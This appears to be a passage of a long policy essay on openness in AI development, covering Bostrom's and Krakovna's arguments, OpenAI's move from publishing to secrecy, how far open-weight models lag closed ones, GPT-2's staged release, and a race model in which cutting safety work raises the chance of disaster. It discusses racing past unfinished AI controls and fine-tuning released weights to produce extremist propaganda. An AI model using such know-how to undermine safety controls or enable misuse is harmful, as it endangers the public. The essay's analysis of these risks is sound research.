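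The ranking fits Krakovna's view, although each group contains different papers, and papers without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. The agents also tended to stop early, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allowed computing time. None of the four agents ran on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A persistent rival with a stronger model would probably do better.

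The difficulty of replicating a paper has been falling fast. In *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rebuild twenty machine learning papers from scratch, and the best agent scored 21.0%. In August 2026, The Decoder reported in *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* that the model scored 93 on the same benchmark. PaperBench gives credit for parts of a replication, whereas Salunkhe and colleagues required an agent to reach a particular number, so a high score on PaperBench does not imply a high score on their test.

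In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, Faraday, to recreate a figure they had removed from a paper. Faraday had an hour and part of one graphics chip for each attempt, and had to find by experiment what the paper left out. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from papers it had not trained on. An agent can therefore learn some of the skill needed to reconstruct code.

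A rival may not need the paper to copy a program. In MirrorCode, a test of AI coding by the research group Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, agents must rebuild a program without its source code, but they can read its documentation, run it and observe its outputs. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. The targets are ordinary tools, such as file compressors, whose outputs an agent can compare with its own. A laboratory's private training program would be much harder to copy this way, because outsiders cannot run it.

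As agents get better at turning papers into programs, a laboratory that publishes its science gains less time by withholding its code. Krakovna's distinction between the two offers less protection, and Bostrom's decision to treat them together looks more reasonable. But these tests involve small experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues limited each one to the equivalent of 96 hours on a single H100, a specialised AI chip. A rival who reconstructs the program for a leading system still needs enough computing power to use it.

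### Hibbard's case for open source

Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had argued for openness for years, based his defence of open source AI partly on that need for computing power. In *Open Source AI*, he doubted that anyone could prove an AI would remain friendly to people, and concluded that as many people as possible should examine its design for flaws. He later wrote a petition, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, with Goertzel and three others. The petition compared AI to Linux, an operating system whose users find and repair its security holes, and asked for transparency about what AI is used for and how it works.

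On 15 March 2016, Krakovna commented in Hibbard's discussion thread *Getting the word out about the petition*. She supported transparency about the uses and workings of AI, but thought the petition should not combine it with a call to open-source advanced AI. She argued that laypeople might do harm with buggy code and that bad actors might misuse code that lacked safeguards. Hibbard replied the next day.

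Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) answered Alexander's essay on the danger of giving designs to careless people. Hibbard expected early human-level AI to need more computing power than all but a few institutions had. The winning system would already use its computers fairly efficiently, leaving little room for sudden improvement. It would also need knowledge that it could gain only by interacting with the world. Progress would therefore be gradual, and a secret project's use of resources and contact with the world would reveal it. Governments could then stop the project if public opinion demanded it.

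Hibbard thought the cost of computing would limit the first AIs to a few, which would earn money, buy more intelligence and pull further ahead. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, expected a balance among many equal AIs. Hibbard wanted openness so that the public could supervise the owners of the first few systems. In another message that March, he speculated that inspection might depend on how much computing power a project had. He warned that regulators could fall behind, as they had when alternatives to banks appeared.

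His main example was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to conceal what its emissions software did. This is a good argument for letting someone outside a company examine its code, but an inspector could do that in confidence, without the company sharing the code with its competitors.

Bostrom also saw a benefit in outside scrutiny, but noted that secrecy prevents outsiders from making a system more powerful as well as from making it safer. Opening the system would favour safety only if outsiders contributed relatively more to safety. He argued that they might, because developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which they can test, and because outsiders may be more willing to do work that benefits everyone. An unusually careful and altruistic group could be more willing than outsiders to do that work, although Bostrom warned that most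 groups will believe they are such a group.

### Where Bostrom and Hibbard part

If advanced AI needs enormous computing power, Hibbard has a good answer to Alexander, because a careless person who downloads the program cannot run it. His answer to Bostrom is weaker, because the few institutions with enough computing power are also the most likely competitors in a race, and shared code would narrow the gaps between them.

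Hibbard and Bostrom also value a short lead differently. Hibbard's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) quoted Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, as saying that data is the real barrier to competitors and that better algorithms give a lead of only a year or so. Hibbard inferred that bad actors would gain little from published algorithms. But a year is twice as long as the pause in Bostrom's example, so a developer that gives away a year's lead may be giving away the time it needs to finish its controls.

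To enforce the pause, governments would need to detect large projects, know which systems lacked adequate controls, and be able to stop those systems in other countries as well as their own. Hibbard relied on public pressure and did not explain how it would restrain two rival governments that each wanted their own project to win.

The choice between them therefore depends less on total computing power than on who has it, and on how much safety work delays the final stage. If one careful developer has far more hardware than its rivals, it can publish its code and still have time to wait. If engineers can build controls early and with little effort, even close rivals can use them without falling behind, and outside reviewers may find flaws the developers missed. But if three developers have similar hardware and the last controls take six months, the first to publish a better algorithm may no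 longer be able to install those controls safely. Gradual progress would not remove that danger if the developer that finishes first gains lasting influence over the others.

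## Can a developer be open early and closed later?

In Bostrom's argument, the danger from openness comes at the end of a race, when the leading developer may need time to finish the controls on its AI. A paper published decades earlier might do little to shorten that time. Bostrom therefore added the proviso that if the kind of AI that makes the control problem critical is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would probably have spread by then anyway. The laboratory could publish freely for years, gain the near-term benefits, and stop publishing before the final stage.

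Suppose a laboratory discovers a better training method in 2020, and its rivals would find it or hear of it within two years even if the laboratory kept it secret. If the final stage begins in 2040, the rivals will have known the method for at least eighteen years whether or not the laboratory publishes, so it will give nobody an advantage. If the final stage begins in 2021, a laboratory that kept the method secret would still be the only one with it when a lead matters most. Early openness therefore gives up little advantage only if the final stage is further away than the time a secret takes to spread.

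The plan also requires the laboratory to recognise when to stop publishing. If it waits for clear signs of advanced AI, it may already have published the decisive idea, and in a hard takeoff there may be few signs. Stopping too soon gives up the benefits of openness without protecting anything.

### A promise that the laboratory can withdraw

Bostrom also wrote that a reversible policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". OpenAI's founders wanted openness largely because they hoped it would prevent a monopoly, but a laboratory that keeps the option of closing can use it just when its technology becomes worth monopolising.

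Whether rivals trust a developer's promise to share the benefits affects how they behave. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival values winning the race at 100, losing to a winner that shares the benefits at 60, and losing to one that keeps them at 0. If it trusts the winner to share, it stands to lose 40 by coming second. If it sees an 80% chance that the winner will break the promise, second place is worth only 12 on average, so it stands to lose 88. It then has more than twice as much to gain from cutting safety work to finish first. Bostrom similarly argued that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose have less motive to put speed before safety and can cooperate more easily.

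Openness might also become binding without a formal promise. Bostrom called this lock-in, and thought it could happen if sharing became an established norm or if developers made commitments they could not easily reverse. Advanced AI, or at least some of its components, would then be more likely to be free as well. Lock-in would create goodwill among rivals, but it would also keep the race close until the end. A commitment strong enough to reassure rivals would also prevent the developer from closing when it needed its lead.

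Bostrom thought that people who oppose openness in the late stages might favour it in the early ones, when its drawbacks are smaller. But he added in a note that if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, a laboratory that starts open gives up an option that a closed one keeps. A single paper or program is easier to open than to close, because a laboratory can publish later what it withholds now but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. How hard it is to change a policy about future work depends instead on how staff, donors and customers react.

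### Reddel's urn

Reddel tried to model this asymmetry in his 2020 thesis. He gave each of his eleven dimensions of openness one of five levels, from very low to very high, and let the levels change once a year. In his model, small changes are more likely than large ones, and recent years influence the next step more than earlier ones.

He then added a bias towards openness, which he took from a mathematical model called a biased Polya process. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and red can stand for a move towards openness. Someone draws a ball and puts it back. If it was blue, they add one ball of each colour. If it was red, they add only red balls, and more of them in later rounds. The chance of drawing red next stays at one half if the first draw is blue, but rises to three quarters if it is red, because they add two red balls. After enough draws, the urn is almost entirely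 red, whatever the first few draws were.

Reddel expected such a bias because scientists and programmers value sharing, OpenAI faced a backlash when it held back GPT-2, and nobody can retract what others have already downloaded. He imagined a world in 2075 in which advanced AI looks close and many people want more secrecy, but researchers who have grown up with extreme openness resist it.

He did not fit the model to any data, and he acknowledged that the bias might be tiny or absent from some dimensions, or that he might be wrong about it. The urn approaches its final state only as the number of draws grows without limit, so the model cannot show whether lock-in would happen before advanced AI arrives. His point about retraction explains why old releases stay public, but a laboratory can still keep its new work secret.

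### How OpenAI planned to close

OpenAI's leaders were discussing an open-then-closed strategy within weeks of the launch. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman about Alexander's essay. He expected the laboratory to become less open as advanced AI approached. He took the name OpenAI to mean that everyone would share in the benefits once the technology existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published part of the exchange in its public reply to Musk's lawsuit.

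Willison (2024), a programmer, quoted more of the email on his blog. In the email, Sutskever accepted that, on Alexander's premises, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He also called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term", and gave recruitment as the reason. OpenAI had left this remark out of the quotation in the main text of its post. A laboratory that is open to help it recruit has less reason to stay open once it can attract staff in other ways.

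The email shows why Bostrom worried about credibility. Only weeks earlier, Altman had told the public that OpenAI's technology would be open source and usable by everyone. Anyone who knew only that statement would have overestimated how firm the promise was. Sutskever's reading also replaced a promise to share science with a promise to share benefits. A developer can close its research and still keep the second promise, but outsiders cannot check it by looking for published papers. The developer also does not have to share the benefits until it has built advanced AI, when others may have little power to enforce the promise.

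In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. This expected shift toward less openness about science and more about safety roughly matches Bostrom's verdicts.

The Charter was fairer to outsiders than a private email, because anyone who read it knew that OpenAI might publish less. But OpenAI stated only an expectation. It set no date or level of capability for the change, and named nobody who would have to approve it. It also did not say how it would treat a discovery that was harmless but commercially valuable.

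### What developers stopped publishing

OpenAI came to disclose less about its models. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, described the model's size, design and training data, although OpenAI did not release the weights. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing used, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI cited safety and the competitive landscape, but the Charter's clause on publishing does not mention the competitive landscape.

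Data that Epoch AI published in May 2026 give a rough picture of later years. They include an estimate of the computing used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released with its weights in August 2025, but none for OpenAI's o3, released without its weights that April. They also include estimates for the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, but not for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A missing estimate is weak evidence that a developer is closed, because Epoch AI can sometimes estimate computing without the developer's help, and because a company could hide this number while publishing its algorithms. Epoch AI also noted that leading closed laboratories sometimes do not release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

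Other companies have changed direction more than once, though mainly over trained models rather than papers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but the company later appeared to back away. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, though it reportedly planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a motive. Alibaba showed signs of moving towards closed releases that spring, but by August The Decoder was describing its Qwen3.8-Max as open-weight.

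These reversals count against a strong lock-in. Several companies moved away from openness within a few years, so either the bias Reddel described was weaker than he feared or commercial pressure overcame it. The reversals also support Bostrom's doubt about credibility, since a rival has little reason to treat a company's current release policy as a promise about its future policy.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

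If withholding science protects a lead, developers that withhold it should stay ahead of everyone else. Nobody has measured this directly. The nearest substitute is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service the developer controls.

Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is lenient, and requiring the open-weight model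 to have the higher estimated score lengthens the lag by half.

*How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model reaching it. Nine of the benchmarks are public, so developers can see the questions and may tune their models to them. The other eight are wholly or partly private.

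Two government bodies have also tested open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability. The leading open-weight model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The newest result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is also about hacking and covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

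| Source | Period or model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average; 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
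| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests. Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Private benchmarks may exaggerate how far open-weight models lag, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the comparison treats as private.

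The trend is not clear either. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. AISI found that the lag in hacking has instead shrunk from the six to ten months it had been through most of 2025. But AISI warned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, performed significantly below the newest closed models.

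A model can be months behind the leading models and still be good enough for much paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic (multi-step, autonomous) tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A developer may therefore have enough of a lead to do safety work without having a monopoly.

### Did secrecy preserve the lead?

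Developers with closed models keep more secrets, but they also have far more computing power. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. This spending pays for experiments as well as training the final model, so it also helps a company find better methods. Epoch AI judged computing to be the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Anthropic might therefore have stayed ahead of these two companies even if it had published everything.

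Comparing closed developers with one another reduces this problem, since the largest all have a lot of computing power. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that score 155.9 and 155.3 on Epoch AI's index. Two weeks later, Google DeepMind released one that scores 156.6. The margins of error are several times larger than these differences. That spring, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by an average of 8 points. Whatever the three companies kept secret, none had a clear lead in publicly available models.

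This comparison bears more directly on Bostrom's argument than the lag of open-weight models does. A leader deciding whether it has time for six months of safety work must look at its nearest rival, which in 2026 is probably another closed developer. Secrecy may still have helped despite the equal scores. Each company's secrets may have offset the others', and an unreleased model may have been well ahead.

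Rivals can learn by hiring researchers as well as by reading papers. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. They also move towards the richest laboratories. Epoch AI put the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leading laboratories may therefore gain more ideas than they lose when researchers move, but nobody has measured this.

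Other laboratories may also rediscover a method. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers built similar models within months, sometimes with several times less computing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. These discoveries were not fully independent, because the original developers had shown that the result was possible, so others knew where to direct their effort.

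A rival can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, and Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion from Claude. It tentatively guessed that training on a rival's answers shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it. Withholding papers cannot prevent this, so a laboratory would have to restrict who can use its model.

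Some of the lag would remain even if rivals learned every secret at once, because they would still need time to train new models. Epoch AI used three months as an example of this training time. That could account for most of a four-month lag, with little of it due to secrecy. Secrecy could matter more on the private benchmarks, where the lag is at least twice as long.

Publication also helps closed developers, who read their open competitors' papers and can use the same ideas with more computing power. A laboratory that stops publishing while others continue keeps its own discoveries private and still learns about theirs. It loses much of that advantage if the others stop publishing too.

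The main unknown is how long the lag would have been if the leaders had kept publishing. If open-weight developers would have needed two months instead of four, secrecy doubled the lead, but if they would have needed three and a half, it hardly mattered. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar discoveries, some published and some withheld, and measure how long rivals took to use each one. The lag in benchmark scores doesn't measure this, because a rival may reach the same score with a different method while the original stays secret for years.

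Even so, the measurements help in assessing Bostrom's proviso. Rivals have usually matched closed models within a year. Publishing a typical discovery several years before the final stage would therefore probably reduce its developer's lead only slightly. This supports early openness, but it also suggests that closing late would be less effective. A laboratory that stops publishing papers in the final year would still lose ideas through departing staff and its model's answers, and a closed rival might be only weeks behind.

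That could change if AI systems take over more of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that leading companies were working faster by using their best models internally, perhaps noticeably but not decisively, and that the gain would probably grow within a few years. A developer could then extend its lead by keeping its best model to itself, even while still publishing papers.

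## Are data and trained models a separate case?

A trained model is separate from the science behind it, so a developer can publish its papers and withhold its best model. Bostrom's list had no entry for trained models, and he discussed data in a note. By 2019 OpenAI was making separate decisions about its papers, code, data and trained models.

### How much depends on data

Apart from privacy, Bostrom judged data much as he judged science and source code. He thought many datasets mattered mainly to one application, since researchers could often use other datasets equally well. Labelled chest X-rays, for example, are very valuable to a company that sells diagnostic software, but someone testing a new training method might learn as much from photographs of cats. In another note, he found it hard to say whether one group could gain a large advantage by controlling data. That would depend on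 which data AI progress most needed at the time, and many important datasets were private and many others public.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning who had just chaired the field's main academic conference, gave data a much larger role. In *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, published in The Guardian three days after OpenAI's launch in 2015, he compared algorithms to recipes, data to eggs and flour, and large computing centres to baking facilities. Google and Facebook had given away only their algorithms. Lawrence thought they probably risked little by doing so, because the real value of both companies lay in the data they held about their users. He said the ideas behind the recent progress had all come from universities, where a shortage of data and computing had held them back. OpenAI could therefore publish every algorithm it had and still leave most people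 unable to use them. Lawrence thought building a system for sharing data might be much harder than sharing algorithms.

Krakovna took nearly the opposite view of the danger, ranking data as safer to share than code because code is hard to work out from data. She was considering what people might misuse and Lawrence what they need in order to benefit, but their answers conflict because a dataset that lets a hospital build a useful system may also let a rival build a competing one. Krakovna's reason applies to a recipient who has no code, but not to one who has a good training program and too few examples, and by 2016 large companies were already giving code away.

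Bostrom's note also fits awkwardly with his warning about close races, because developers that share their data as well as their code differ mainly in computing power. How much a shared dataset matters depends on whether rivals could have found a substitute. They can collect their own text from the public web, but they cannot recreate a search company's private records of what its users searched for and clicked on. An irreplaceable dataset may affect a race more than a program does, so replaceability is a better guide than a fixed ranking of data against code.

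Bostrom and Krakovna did not discuss data that AI systems themselves produce. Smaller models can gain much of a strong model's ability by training on its answers, as they did with DeepSeek-R1's, so a developer that publishes a large collection of such answers is giving away part of that ability.

### How trained models became a separate item

Trained models entered the discussion gradually. Brundage and colleagues mentioned them in 2018, but only as part of a package with source code and tutorials. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would withhold the dataset, the training code and the weights. That July, Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) listed source code, training data and trained models as separate things to release, along with papers, complete systems that anyone can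 run, and ideas for harmful uses. Each item could vary by degree. A trained model, for example, could be weaker or stronger, and easier or harder for others to adapt.

The clearest explanation for the split came from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They were interested in misuse rather than races, and asked which people a publication helps most. Their answer was people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. They called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and argued that it differs for each thing a laboratory might publish:

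- A strong new insight helps highly capable groups that had not quite reached it themselves.
- Code helps less capable groups, since the strongest could write the program from the paper.
- Weights help people who cannot afford to train the model, so their importance grows with the cost of training.

Training a language model takes far more computing than using it briefly. By a common rule of thumb, training on a word takes about three times as much computing as generating one. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text, which is roughly 7 billion words. Training on that text once takes about as much computing as generating 20 billion words, or 40 million articles of 500 words each. Someone with only the code and data has to do this training before generating any articles, so having the weights saves almost all the computing needed to produce a thousand.

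If training took a few minutes on a laptop, anyone with the code and data could produce the weights, and listing trained models separately would add little. That may be why the early lists left them out, but the omission became harder to defend as training grew more expensive. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) points out that publishing the code and knowledge behind a highly capable model does not distribute its capabilities, because few organisations have the resources to build one.

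Machine learning researchers surveyed for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) were less willing to require researchers to share code, training data or trained models than to require a general description of methods. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observed in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that "open-sourcing" in AI typically meant releasing a model's weights and its architecture, the design that determines how the weights work together. In seven years the usual meaning of openness had moved from papers and programs to architecture and weights, which Bostrom had not listed.

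### What OpenAI released of GPT-2

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and can continue a prompt for a page or more by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It therefore tried a "staged release", making larger versions public over time so that people could study each one before the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, describes the intervals between releases as time for analysing risks and benefits.

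| Date in 2019 | Weights released to everyone | Released with them | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper, and code for generating text with the model | Withheld |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and part of the training data | Shared with partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, and a legal agreement that others could use when sharing models | Largest model shared with four research organisations |
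| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code, and a model for detecting GPT-2's text | None |

OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million because of a counting error. The date of the last stage comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

A laboratory can release a trained model in stages more easily than it can an idea. OpenAI could publish a smaller version of GPT-2 and measure what the next size would add. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest model.

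The text samples released in May were another intermediate option, because researchers could use them to practise telling GPT-2's writing from a person's without having the larger models. There were about 250,000 samples for each combination of model size and sampling method.

OpenAI did not release the full training data in any of the four stages. But it had explained that it collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points of "karma", a score based on users' votes. Another team could gather similar pages the same way. In this case Bostrom was right that one dataset can often replace another, and withholding the data probably gave OpenAI little protection.

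Withholding the weights had more effect, but only for a time. OpenAI knew from the start that some researchers could reproduce its results, and hoped to limit how many organisations could initially do so. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet publicly released a model of the largest size, although several organisations had built the systems to train one.

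Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, then replicated GPT-2 and published their version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they wrote that the model was so easy to replicate that an "overwhelming number" of interested parties could do it. They started from the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and could reuse many of its hyperparameters. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's training code, but the GPT-2 paper and Grover's code were enough to replace it.

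The high cost of training keeps a model scarce only until one group that has trained it publishes the weights. After that, people who could never have trained the model can use it. The students took the ease of replication as a reason to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this kind of reasoning in general, arguing that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If five groups each publish because one of the others might, each has helped cause the outcome it considered inevitable.

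### Dividing a system into parts

Later writers divided AI systems much more finely. In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than forty researchers, developers and others to work out what "open" should mean in AI. The resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and subdivides each. Code includes separate programs for preparing data, training the model, running it and evaluating it. Weights include the finished model, copies saved partway through training, and versions adapted to particular tasks.

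The group also distinguished a model from the system around it. A chatbot, for example, may add an interface, hidden instructions and a filter for harmful answers to its model. Each part can have its own licence, documentation and safeguards. *Unbundling AI Openness* also counts computing power and labour as components, and treats each component as having its own spectrum of openness.

These lists are more useful when tied to what people can do with each part. Paris and colleagues studied 98 concepts of openness from many disciplines, including open surgery and open water. They distinguished the actions that openness permits from the effects people want from it, such as transparency or democratisation. A developer can permit an action by releasing a file, but the effect depends on who uses the file and how.

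| What a recipient has | Run | Modify | Reproduce | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | No | Can change the method, but has no system to alter | Must write the code, find data and train | The reasoning and reported results |
| Training code | Only after training a model | Can change the program before training | Needs suitable data and computing power | The training method |
| Training data | No | Can add or remove examples before training | Needs code and computing power | What the model learned from |
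| Weights and the code that runs them | Yes, with suitable hardware | Can train the model further | Can copy the model, but not repeat its training | The model's behaviour and internal workings |
| All of these | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | All of the above |
| Access through the developer's service | Yes, on the developer's terms | Only as the developer allows | No | Mainly behaviour |

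Modifying a model is much easier than reproducing it. One of OpenAI's partners, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. The centre needed GPT-2's weights and some new text, but did not have to repeat the original training.

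The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source software, published its first definition of open source AI in October 2024. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers must supply the code, the weights and "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, but they may keep the data themselves private. GPT-2's case suggests that a good description may let a team build a similar dataset and train a similar model, but does not let the team check exactly what the original learned from.

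The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Smith and colleagues note that DeepSeek published the model's weights and training methods but not its training data. People can run R1 on their own computers, train it further and try its methods on their own data, but they cannot repeat the original training or trace the model's behaviour to particular training examples. For instance, users found that DeepSeek would not talk about Tiananmen Square. Someone with the weights can study that refusal and try to remove it, but cannot look up which examples produced it.

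People also dispute whether the training data or the weights are the real "source" of a model. Some compare the data to source code because the weights encode statistical patterns from the data. Others object that privacy, licences and consent make full release impractical. The comparison with software works only in part, because which component is more useful depends on the change someone wants to make. The weights are the easiest starting point for teaching a model a new style. But to remove a document that the model should never have been trained on, a developer may have to delete it from the dataset and retrain the model. Basdevant and colleagues knew of no trivial way to remove such information from the weights.

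### Correcting the early list

Bostrom's list needs a separate entry for trained models, and adding one changes his argument about races. A leader that publishes only its code keeps its advantage in computing power and data. A model's weights are the product of both, so if the leader also published the weights of its newest model, its rivals could use that model without having trained it. The leader would lose exclusive use of that model, though it could still run more copies and train the next one faster.

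Rivals would not learn how to train a successor from the weights alone. The weights also lose value as better models appear, whereas researchers can keep building on a published idea. Publishing an old model's weights may therefore do less to make a race closer than publishing a new training method. But when a model is already dangerous, the weights matter more than the method to people who could never afford to train one.

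This also changes how Krakovna's warning about releasing the code for an artificial general intelligence applies. If deep learning produces such a system, people will need its weights as well as code to run it. Someone with only the training code would first have to find data and pay for the training. Hibbard's reassurance that few institutions could afford the necessary computing is more convincing for training a system than for running one.

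Releasing a trained model also leads to other kinds of openness. People need to know a model's size and architecture to use its weights, so a developer that publishes the weights cannot keep those details secret, as OpenAI kept GPT-4's. The weights may also reveal some of the training data. Basdevant and colleagues warn that releasing a model instead of its dataset does not necessarily protect privacy, so Bostrom's concern about users' privacy applies to trained models too.

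His single entry for data also needs dividing. The Columbia framework lists separate datasets for initial training, later adjustments, people's preferences between answers, and evaluation. These differ in how they would help a rival or an overseer. Publishing the evaluation questions lets outsiders repeat the test but makes high scores less meaningful, as on any public benchmark. Publishing the initial training data doesn't have this effect unless the data include the questions.

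Even with a complete list, judging each item alone would not be enough. Bostrom allowed for releases that reveal information about one another, but two releases can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the composition problem, so Seger and colleagues wanted standards that consider the risks of different combinations of components. These components can come from different developers, as when the Brown students used OpenAI's paper and Grover's code. A laboratory that plans to publish a dataset therefore has to consider which programs and models others have already released.

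## Does disclosing capabilities calm a race or intensify it?

Disclosing what a laboratory's systems can do doesn't give rivals anything to build with, as sharing code, data or weights would. Bostrom still had mixed views on such disclosure, because it can help governments and the public prepare but may also lead rivals to hurry.

### Foresight and government control

Bostrom counted both what a developer's systems can already do and its expected timeline as part of openness about capabilities. He thought disclosing them would help outsiders influence AI or adapt to it. In particular, he thought better forecasts of the risks from the control problem would lead people to invest more in solutions when those solutions are most needed.

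A government that does not know whether dangerous AI is five years away or thirty might compromise by funding a modest safety programme. If dangerous AI is five years away, the programme will be too small. A credible report from the leading laboratory about its capabilities would then give the government a reason to spend more. Bostrom noted that this kind of planning requires openness about plans and capabilities but not about technical details.

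Bostrom was less sure about disclosure making nationalisation easier, because whether a government takeover would be good may depend on who would otherwise control advanced AI. He cautiously judged that, on balance, giving foresight to many different groups would help with the political problem.

A laboratory can warn a government privately, which gives officials advance notice and a chance to intervene. Rivals learn nothing unless the news leaks. Public disclosure also helps everyone a private briefing leaves out, such as foreign governments, independent safety researchers and voters who want to judge how their government responds.

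But Bostrom also mentioned a possible cost in a note. In a simple model he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, transparency about capabilities would, on average, worsen the race and make it less likely that anyone solves the control problem, even if the information helped nobody design AI.

### A race in which caution costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

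For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6 and loses to a team with capability 1 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.7. The winner then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

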